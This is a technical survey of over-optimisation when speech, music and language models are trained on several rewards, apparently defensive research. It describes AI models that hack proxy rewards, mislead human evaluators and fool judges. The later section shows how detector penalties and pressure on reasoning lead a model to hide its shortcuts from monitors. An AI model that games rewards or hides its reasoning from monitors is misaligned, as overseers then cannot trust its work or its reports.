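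The minimum standard deviation for the combined accuracy and similarity score is 0.005. Suppose this score has a standard deviation of only 0.0005 in some group, while an independent naturalness score varies by more than its own minimum. Normalising the scores separately without a minimum would make each supply half the variance of the total. Applying the minimum reduces the accuracy and similarity score's share to 1%.

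This protection fails when every score in a group barely varies. GRPO then divides the combined score by its small standard deviation within the group, which magnifies the differences again. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, also stops a nearly constant score from dominating a group in which another score varies. Cai and colleagues did not run GDPO for comparison, so their argument remains untested.

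### FlowTTS-GRPO: gains that listeners confirmed

*FlowTTS-GRPO* is the main evidence that training on proxies need not damage speech. Wang and colleagues started from two open voice-cloning models, CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS. In CosyVoice 3, they trained only the network that turns speech tokens into sound. F5-TTS generates speech directly from text, without a language model.

They also tried drawing one reward at random for each prompt. All the outputs for that prompt are then compared on the same reward, so differences in scale between the rewards do not matter. A developer can prioritise some rewards by making them more likely to be drawn. This worked, but the scores fluctuated early in training. Training on the weighted sum of normalised rewards improved the scores faster and more steadily.

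Audio quality traded off against speaker similarity. With similarity and accuracy each weighted at 1, raising the weight of DNSMOS, a predicted audio quality score, from 0.2 to 1 made quality improve faster and similarity more slowly. At a weight of 0.2, DNSMOS hardly changed from its starting level. The team chose 0.4.

The table gives scores before and after training, with errors counted in characters for Chinese and words for English. The reward measured similarity with the ERes2Net network, so WavLM serves as a held-out evaluator.

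| Model and test set | Error (%) | Similarity (ERes2Net, rewarded) | Similarity (WavLM, held out) | DNSMOS (rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, Chinese | 1.20 → 1.26 | 0.830 → 0.859 | 0.777 → 0.804 | 3.35 → 3.54 |
| CosyVoice 3, English | 2.42 → 2.49 | 0.770 → 0.818 | 0.701 → 0.743 | 3.23 → 3.46 |
| CosyVoice 3, hard Chinese | 7.32 → 7.08 | 0.808 → 0.844 | 0.757 → 0.792 | 3.39 → 3.56 |
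| F5-TTS, Chinese | 1.81 → 1.55 | 0.796 → 0.827 | 0.760 → 0.777 | 3.31 → 3.51 |
| F5-TTS, English | 1.88 → 1.73 | 0.753 → 0.790 | 0.677 → 0.705 | 3.15 → 3.41 |

Similarity rose in every row when measured with the held-out network, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of ERes2Net. Ten native speakers of each language compared 30 samples from before and after training. For both models, they preferred the trained versions overall and for resemblance to the target voice.

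CosyVoice 3's English word error rate rose slightly even though accuracy was part of the reward. If the 1,088 test sentences average ten words, the increase amounts to about eight extra errors and could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, the error rate rose in seven of nine languages, most of all in French (from 10.66% to 11.69%), which suggests a small but real loss of accuracy. Similarity improved in all nine languages. Training had used only Chinese and English, and the accuracy reward had levelled off near 0.99, so it could do little to prevent pronunciation errors in other languages.

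The method can also recover the similarity that CosyVoice 3 loses when developers train its language model for accuracy. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, this training had lowered English word error rate from 2.42% to 1.70% but had also lowered WavLM similarity from 0.701 to 0.693. Adding the newly trained sound network raised similarity to 0.737 and the error rate to 1.83%, both better than the original model's.

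Three things limit what this success shows. The team chose the CosyVoice 3 checkpoint using sentences from the test sets, so the error rates in the table are slightly too low. The team did not train CosyVoice 3's language model, which determines the words and probably much of the timing, so training had less scope to flatten the delivery than with the Korean voice. The listening test did not measure expressiveness separately.

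### Rewards for pauses and natural delivery

Prosody is harder to add to a reward than similarity, since no standard network measures it. In *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*, Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) reward one part of prosody, the placement of pauses. A language model marks several plausible pause patterns for each text in advance, and the voice model earns 1 if the pauses in its speech match one of them and 0 otherwise.

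Zhong and colleagues trained Llasa, a model from the same family as the Korean voice's base model, adding each new reward to the earlier ones. The length reward favours speech that lasts about as long as expected from the text and the speaker's pace. The certainty reward penalises the model when its next-token predictions are too uncertain.

| Rewards | Chinese character error rate (%) | Chinese MOS | English MOS |
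|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| Accuracy and similarity | 1.31 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Length added | 1.23 | 3.81 | 3.75 |
| Certainty added | 1.12 | 4.01 | 3.90 |
| Pause patterns added | 1.10 | 4.25 | 4.12 |

Accuracy and similarity account for only about a fifth of the total gain in ratings, and the pause reward for about two fifths. These shares depend on the order in which the team added the rewards, and the paper gives no margins of error. The certainty reward may also reduce variety, which would not show up in ratings of single recordings.

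*M5-TTS* also uses a pause reward, which checks that the gaps between characters have acceptable lengths. The paper compares the complete training recipe only with a version that had no reward training, so the pause reward's contribution is unknown. It measures naturalness with a network trained on human preferences, not with listeners.

Cai and colleagues instead trained a network, called a critic, to judge whole recordings. They first asked listeners to rank six open voice systems in a blind test. All six read the same sentences in the same cloned voices, so a preference for a particular speaker could not affect the ranking. Human recordings of the sentences went at the top of the ranking. The critic learned this order from four of the systems and placed the other two, which it had not seen in training, about where listeners had ranked them.

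Because the critic might recognise each system by its characteristic sound, Cai and colleagues also made versions of every recording with progressively shorter pauses. They trained the critic to lower its score at each step and to give the different systems similar scores once all the pauses were gone, on the assumption that any remaining difference reflected the system's identity. That assumption is questionable because systems may also differ in pitch and emphasis, and removing pauses leaves those differences in place. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the critic on pitch and emphasis in an equally targeted way.

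Audio8-TTS went through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO on accuracy and similarity, then GRPO with the critic added to those two rewards.

| Stage | Error, nine main languages (%) | Similarity | Error, 13 other languages (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.41 | 0.639 | 22.36 | 0.638 |
| Accuracy and similarity | 5.01 | 0.643 | 22.53 | 0.637 |
| Critic added | 4.86 | 0.661 | 20.77 | 0.679 |

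The accuracy-and-similarity stage lowered errors in all nine main languages, but listeners rated the model about the same as before. After the stage with the critic, its Elo rating was "substantially higher". Cai and colleagues do not report the Elo ratings, the number of listeners or margins of error, so readers cannot judge the size or certainty of the gain. They also did not compare the model with one trained for equally long on accuracy and similarity alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. This is especially true of the gains in accuracy and similarity, which the last stage continued to reward.

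### Constraints with an adjustable multiplier

In the critic's training, recordings with shortened pauses received lower scores, so Audio8-TTS could probably raise its reward by preserving or lengthening its pauses. Silences in the voice for older listeners had doubled under a reward with a similar flaw. The rewards for accuracy and similarity would have done little to prevent longer pauses.

Cai and colleagues added a penalty based on the ratio of the output's duration to that of a human recording of the same sentence. The penalty is zero up to a ratio of 1.35 and then grows as log(ratio/1.35), up to a cap. An output twice as long as the recording gets a penalty of 0.39 before the team standardises the penalties within each group.

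They raised the penalty's weight while more than 15% of outputs exceeded the limit and lowered it when fewer did. This procedure, called dual ascent, lets developers set a target they can understand instead of guessing a fixed weight. In the final model, duration stayed within 6% of its initial value, and fewer than 5% of outputs were more than 50% longer than the human recording. They do not report how long the speech would have become without the penalty.

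In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to the rewards themselves. They trained a small dialogue model on two rewards, one for overlap with reference replies and one for matching the intent of those replies. A separate evaluation metric improved as each reward rose to a certain level, then declined as the reward rose further. They therefore set those levels as targets and adjusted each reward's multiplier during training so that training would not push the rewards far beyond them.

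Setting a target level for each reward addresses over-optimisation more directly than using a fixed weight, which keeps rewarding increases in a score after they have stopped being useful. But in the experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues, the two rewards were correlated, so the best level for one depended on the other. A developer who looks for each level separately can therefore get both wrong. Finding the levels also requires a trusted measure of quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues used an automatic one.

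### Rewards that depend on passing a test

Another option is to give one reward only when an output passes a threshold on another. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where they wanted correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens. If the rewards for correctness and length are simply added, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long correct one. Shortening an answer is easier than solving the problem, and models trained on the sum earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

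Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and the share changed clearly only at 0.25. The team then gave the length reward only for correct answers, so a short wrong answer received no reward. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
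|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the plain length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. GDPO with the conditional reward was the only combination that improved accuracy. It still removed most of the overlong answers, though fewer than the plain reward did. A program can check correctness almost perfectly in mathematics, but in speech the condition would usually be another proxy, and a model that learned to exploit it would get both rewards.

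A threshold can also make a reward easier to satisfy. *FlexiVoice* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a voice-cloning model to speak with a requested emotion. One reward came from an emotion classifier, and another was meant to preserve the speaker's identity. When the identity reward was a similarity score, emotional control stayed about the same or got worse. People change their pitch, pace and volume when they are happy or angry, and speaker-recognition networks respond partly to such changes. The similarity score therefore penalised expressive speech even when the voice was recognisably the same.

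The team replaced the score with a pass-or-fail check of whether both recordings came from the same speaker, and emotional control then improved markedly. When every output in a group passes, the check has no effect on training, so training can make the voice more expressive. When one of eight outputs fails, the failed output's advantage for that reward is about −2.5, which strongly discourages the model from producing similar outputs.

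The speaker check limited but did not prevent the loss of speaker identity. For English sentences with a neutral reference voice, the share of outputs with the requested emotion rose from 58.8% before post-training to 89.4% after it, while the share that passed the speaker check fell from 99.2% to 91.0%. Training did not reward word accuracy, and transcription errors increased in five of six test conditions. Chen and colleagues point out that speech recognisers make more mistakes on emotional speech and that listeners usually rated the final model's audio quality higher. The emotion figures are less convincing because emotion2vec supplied both the reward and the test scores. Listeners also judged the emotion better in most conditions, but they heard only five samples per condition.

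Chen and colleagues also compared training on all the rewards together with introducing them in stages. Their last stage added a reward for following open-ended style instructions, while keeping some of the earlier emotion training. The staged model followed 79.3% of complex English instructions, compared with 75.5% for the model trained on both tasks at once. The researchers suggest that the two tasks conflicted during training.

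### Preference pairs that win on every reward

With DPO, a developer can combine rewards when choosing the preference pairs. *MR-FlowDPO* does this for music with three rewards. CLAP measures how well the music matches the caption, and Audiobox measures production quality. The third reward measures musical consistency. It comes from a network trained to recognise recurring patterns in music, and is high when the network confidently identifies the pattern at each moment.

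The reference model generates 16 clips for each of 20,000 captions. Two clips form a pair only if one beats the other by more than 95% of all differences on one reward and by at least the median difference on the other two. This excludes pairs in which a clip gains on one reward and loses on another, so the model never trains on an example of trading caption match for production quality. The method needs no weights to put the scores on a common scale, but the more strongly two rewards conflict, the fewer pairs qualify.

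The table shows how the results changed as the team added rewards. Tempo variation is the standard deviation of the estimated beats per minute across a clip, so lower values mean a steadier rhythm. None of the rewards measures it directly. Lower values are also better for Fréchet audio distance.

| Rewards | CLAP | Production quality | Tempo variation | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
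| None | 0.33 | 7.58 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Caption match | 0.38 | 7.80 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Caption match and production quality | 0.35 | 8.33 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 0.37 | 8.26 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training on caption match alone made the rhythm less steady, but adding the consistency reward made it steadier than it had been originally. Using Audiobox's enjoyment score as the third reward instead raised tempo variation to 8.19. Audiobox's scores tend to rise together, so the enjoyment score probably added little that the production quality score had not already covered.

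Silence and noise could also score highly on the consistency reward, so the team excluded clips with very high consistency scores from the pairs.

Fréchet audio distance, which was not a reward, more than doubled, but listeners preferred the trained model to the original by 25 percentage points (wins minus losses), with a margin of error of 12. The metric may be a poor guide to what people like, or its rise may reflect a loss of variety, which these comparisons could not detect. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

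### Averaging separately trained models

All these methods fix the balance between rewards before or during training. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded Soups*, postpone that choice. They make several copies of one model, train each on a different reward, and then average the copies' weights, meaning the numbers inside the networks:

averaged model = a · (model trained on reward 1) + (1 − a) · (model trained on reward 2).

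A developer can try many values of a without further training. With a weighted sum of rewards, each new balance requires another run.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. It tends to work here because both copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it. The average should also beat picking one of the two models at random for each prompt, which scores exactly halfway between them on each reward when a is 0.5. In experiments on text and images, Ramé and colleagues found that averaged weights generally did better than random picking and often came close to models trained on the corresponding mixture of rewards.

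Each copy trains on a single reward, so a reward with a larger scale cannot dominate the others. But each copy is also fully exposed to the faults of its own reward. Averaging can dilute a fault that only one copy has learned, such as a preference for long answers. If both rewards favour long answers, both copies will learn to write them, and every average of the two will write them too.

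## Defences against over-optimisation and where they fail

Adding a reward helps only with qualities that someone has thought of and can score. Other defences try to limit the damage from faults nobody has found yet by restricting how far training moves the model, making the scorer harder to exploit, or checking the results with a separate measure.

### Staying close to the reference model

KL penalties and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. They work if the proxy is most accurate on the kinds of output the reference model produces.

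Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference model. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with true quality on the reference model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has lower true quality than the reference model. In one of their traffic simulations, the reward was average speed, which normally goes with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. A policy whose true quality has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the reference model's is over-optimised, but it has not hacked its reward by this definition.

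Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true quality:

(gain in quality)/s_q ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy)/s_p − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and quality on the reference model's outputs, and s_p and s_q are their standard deviations on those outputs. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs, minus 1.

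The limit comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows true quality and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If the proxy is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the remainder has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from true quality.

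In Gans's three-output example, where ρ is 0.88, the limit is close to the actual change in quality. At β = 0.05, quality must rise by at least 0.081, and it rises by 0.114. At β = 0.005, quality could fall by up to 0.201, and it falls by 0.188. As β drops from 0.05 to 0.005, the KL divergence grows fivefold, from 0.47 to 2.3 nats, while the chi-squared divergence grows thirtyfold, from 0.78 to 23. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much heavier than a KL penalty on an output that has become far more common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, the KL divergence was only 0.003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 10 billion.

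A developer could estimate ρ before training, using only quality ratings of the reference model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate for long outputs, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 ± 0.27 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94 ± 0.07 (medians of five runs, with standard deviations). Nearly all of the benefit came from having a penalty at all, and the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs. The team chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer cannot usually do. They did not train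 a model directly on the large reward model for comparison, because a model optimised enough against it learned to hack it too.

The type of penalty matters more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, but a chi-squared penalty on the situations the policy encountered and the actions it took in them did improve on it. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations.

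A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with DPO at five values of β, the penalty strength, and rated the stories with a gold judge. The weakest penalty, β = 0.002, produced the highest-rated stories, with a peak Elo of 1122 compared with 357 at β = 0.1.

Early stopping avoids the need to choose a penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty achieved little more than early stopping. But the proxy keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers need a trusted measure of quality to know when to stop. The size of a change is also an incomplete measure of its risk. Wahi notes that developers who optimise a model's written instructions sometimes limit how many words may change, although a one-line edit can substantially alter the model's behaviour.

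### Extra constraints for flow-matching generators

Flow-matching generators, such as the voice model F5-TTS, turn random noise into an output by moving it along a learned path in small steps. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective changes only the probabilities of outputs that the reference model can already produce. But training a flow-matching generator changes the paths, so they may lead to outputs that the reference model never produced.

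Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, call this manifold drift. If the reference model's outputs lie on a smooth surface and a training step pushes an output even partly at right angles to it, a small enough step always moves the output off the surface. They do not claim that every training step does this, but they suspect that DPO is prone to it because its loss rewards the model for reproducing rejected samples badly without specifying what to produce instead.

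The proposed remedy adds a term that keeps the model accurate on preferred samples. On an artificial test that combined preference with staying on the surface, it scored 0.899, compared with 0.629 for DPO alone. DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning on preferred samples scored 0.857, so this much simpler method gave most of the gain.

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, found a more specific symptom in image generators. Reward training made the velocity, the size and direction of each movement along the path, 5% to 15% larger than in the reference model. The images had exaggerated contrast and edges that were too sharp. Scaling the velocity back when generating images did not help, because the rest of the network had adapted to the larger values. The team instead added a penalty during training,

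λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_ref‖²)/‖v_ref‖²),

where v is the trained model's velocity and v_ref the reference model's. It is zero unless the velocity has grown.

Two AI judges preferred the images from the penalised models in all seven settings, and the rewards hardly changed. Stopping the unpenalised training earlier did not work as well, and the new penalty also improved a measure of photographic realism when combined with a KL penalty. Both projects tested only images and artificial data, and evaluated the results with AI models or automatic scores, so it is unknown whether speech and music generators have the same faults or would benefit from the same fixes.

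### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. The scores often differ on outputs unlike the training data, and this difference serves as a warning.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five models all give answer A a score of 0.6. Four of them give answer B 0.9, and the fifth gives it 0.1. B has the higher average, 0.74 to 0.6, but A has the higher minimum, 0.6 to 0.1. A also scores higher when twice the variance is subtracted, because B falls to 0.54 while A stays at 0.6.

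In best-of-n selection, the two cautious rules practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved final quality by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. In PPO training, they always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering quality. A single reward model had needed a stronger penalty, which did lower quality. The experiments measured quality with a gold reward model, and the proxies' errors came partly from their limited size and from artificial label noise. Such errors vary between ensemble members.

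Errors that all members of an ensemble share cause no disagreement. If half of each model's error variance is common to all and half is independent, averaging five models reduces the total variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pre-training runs than when only their fine-tuning differed. Even then, they failed to stop some habits, such as formatting answers as lists.

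Running several reward models on every output takes a lot of computation. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models so that only one network has to run. In comparisons judged by an AI model, a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But averaging does not remove errors that all the reward models have learned.

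An ensemble cannot protect a quality that none of its members measures. Five speech recognisers might all agree on a monotone recording, because none of them scores prosody. RRPO repairs a single emotion classifier instead of combining several, but it too addresses only errors in the score, not qualities the score leaves out.

### Judges that reason before they decide

A language model can act as the reward model by reading two outputs and choosing the better one. Training it to write out its reasoning before choosing tends to improve its accuracy on fixed test sets.

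Raychev and colleagues tested whether more accurate judges also produce better story-writing models when used for training. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on Reddit users' votes on 21,000 pairs of stories and matched such votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, some with supervised fine-tuning to answer immediately and others with GRPO to reason first. Each judge then supplied preferences for DPO. The policy generated two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the pair was discarded if the judge preferred a different story each time.

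Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of judges that answer at once (peak Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
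| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Even among reasoning judges, accuracy did not reliably predict which judge would train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% accuracy, saved partway through its training, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of human-written stories, but during policy training the judge compares stories that the policy has adapted to it.

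The experiment does not show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. In addition, the gold judge answers at once, so it may share preferences with other judges that do the same. Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with a different, larger AI judge. The policies trained by judges that answered at once won 42 of 80 comparisons, compared with the roughly 60 expected from the gold judge's ratings.

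*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with reasoning judges producing policies that a gold judge rated higher. Those judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, whereas Raychev's had learned only from its verdicts. The advantage depended on access to that reasoning and on letting the judges reason at length. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter policy found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, so a high rating from a strong judge may itself be a result of over-optimisation.

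Larger judges helped more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, the five best snapshots had an average gold rating of 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. But larger or more accurate judges do not necessarily preserve variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot trained with a judge that answered immediately began with the same line.

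### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them. This needs no separate judge, but an update that changes how the model writes also changes how it scores answers.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on its own current answers matched those of GPT-5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started at 84.8% agreement on a safety task. After three rounds of self-rewarding training, its answer quality, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers corrected some of its wrong verdicts, quality reached 95.6%. When they corrupted enough verdicts to lower the initial agreement to 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points.

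Most of that fall came from the feedback loop. In a control experiment, the team froze the judge in its initial state. After the same first update, quality fell by a further 0.1 points with the frozen judge and by 12.8 points with the judge that kept changing. A frozen copy is therefore safer, at least in this setting, although the policy can still learn to exploit its fixed errors. The team's remedy removes the parts of each update that would most affect how the model judges. The level of agreement at which training began to do harm varied between models and tasks, so 84.8% is not a general threshold.

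### Fresh human preferences

Collecting new human judgments during training corrects a reward model where the policy is currently exploiting it. Suppose a reward model overrates a type of answer that makes up 0.1% of the reference model's outputs. A set of 10,000 comparisons between pairs of those outputs would contain about 20 examples. If training has raised that type to 20% of the policy's outputs, 200 new comparisons would contain about 80. New comparisons are therefore much more informative about the fault than old ones, but only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

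*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, describes updating both the reward models and the chatbots about once a week with new human comparisons. A similar cycle removed the overlong pauses from the voice for older listeners. But repeated rounds do not always help. The last of three rounds of DPO lowered the Korean voice's rating.

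People judge outputs more slowly than training produces them, so their judgments usually serve to train a reward model. The policy can start to exploit that model again before the next batch of judgments arrives.

Collecting more judgments does not correct the raters' own errors. Wen and colleagues trained models that misled human evaluators, and a new reward model trained on those evaluators' labels would have learned to favour the same persuasive mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Giving raters more time, reference material or tools for checking answers addresses their errors more directly than hiring more raters.

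### Held-out evaluators and listening tests

A held-out evaluator can reveal that a model has exploited its reward, but it doesn't stop the model from doing so. It works best when its errors differ from those of the reward. In the Anthropic paper, researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the chatbot against one and monitored it with the other. The two scores eventually diverged, which exposed errors specific to the first reward model. Any bias common to the raters would have affected both halves and stayed hidden.

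A held-out evaluator gradually becomes a target if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 50 saved versions of a model are equally good and a test measures each with a random error of 0.05 points. The highest score will be about 0.11 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts would remove this error, but it would not help if the evaluator consistently overrates some kind of output. Choosing the highest-scoring version then favours that kind of output, just as best-of-n does when choosing between single outputs.

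This can happen without anyone training on the metric. Raychev and colleagues saved about 47 snapshots of each policy's outputs and compared the policies' highest ratings from the gold judge. They also averaged each run's five best snapshots, which reduces the influence of a single lucky score but not of the gold judge's consistent preferences. Such preferences may partly explain the disappointing result with the other judge. Publishing mainly the methods that score well on a shared metric, such as PESQ for noise removal, has a similar effect across a research field.

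A developer can slow over-optimisation by choosing models with one evaluator and keeping another for a final check. If a model fails that check and the developer goes back to choose another version, the second evaluator has also become part of the selection.

Listening tests are harder to exploit because nobody can run them thousands of times, but for the same reason they often miss small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly the following number of independent comparisons.

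| True share preferring one version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Repeated judgments by the same listeners provide less information than independent ones, so real tests need more judgments. The 52 judgments of the trained music generator were only enough to detect a strong preference.

The question put to listeners also affects which faults a test detects. Listeners asked for an overall preference may choose a cleaner recording even if it has lost emotion, and a naturalness rating does not show whether a voice has misread a word. Listeners who hear one recording at a time cannot judge variety, so a test of variety has to present several outputs for the same prompt.

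### Penalties for detected shortcuts

When developers can recognise a shortcut, they may subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a detector finds it. The detector is then part of the reward, so training favours outputs that it misses.

The exact solution shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are honest, 18% take a shortcut and mention it, and 2% take it without mentioning it. Shortcuts earn 0.2 more reward than honest work, β is 0.1, and a detector that recognises only the mentioned shortcuts subtracts 0.5 from their reward.

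| | Honest | Mentioned shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Trained without the penalty | 35% | 58% | 6% |
| Trained with the penalty | 84% | 1% | 15% |

The penalty reduces the total number of shortcuts, but the detector now finds them in only 1% of answers, when 16% contain them.

Google observed a similar shift in the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning is useful for monitoring because it often shows when the model is taking a shortcut. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small existing training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate the effect of applying training pressure to the reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while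 signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The frequency of such terms is a poor measure of how many shortcuts remained visible. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed about level. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, though it is only one small run.

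Penalties work better when they apply to the unwanted property itself. Software can measure how long a recording lasts, so the duration limit on Audio8-TTS left little room for hidden violations. Detectors of faults that are harder to measure need to be checked on examples they did not flag, because a falling detection rate can mean either fewer faults or better-hidden ones.

### Matching the defence to the gap

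A defence that corrects wrong scores may not protect a quality that the reward doesn't measure, or one that exists only across many outputs.

| Defence | Omitted quality | Mis-scored quality | Quality of the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the reference model | Limits the loss, and also the gains | Limits exploitation, but not of errors close to the reference model | Slows the loss of variety |
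| Ensemble of reward models | No help if every member omits it | Helps where members' errors differ | No help if members score single outputs |
| Stronger judge | Helps only if the judge is asked to assess it and can | Often helps, but accuracy on fixed tests is a poor guide | No help if it compares single outputs |
| Fresh human preferences | Helps if raters notice the quality | Corrects the reward model's errors, but not the raters' | No help if raters compare single outputs |
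| Held-out evaluators and listening tests | Reveal the loss if they measure that quality | Reveal errors that they don't share with the reward | Reveal the loss only if they compare many outputs |
| Penalty for detected faults | Helps if the fault is directly measurable | Reduces detected forms, but may favour hidden ones | Helps only if the detector examines sets of outputs |
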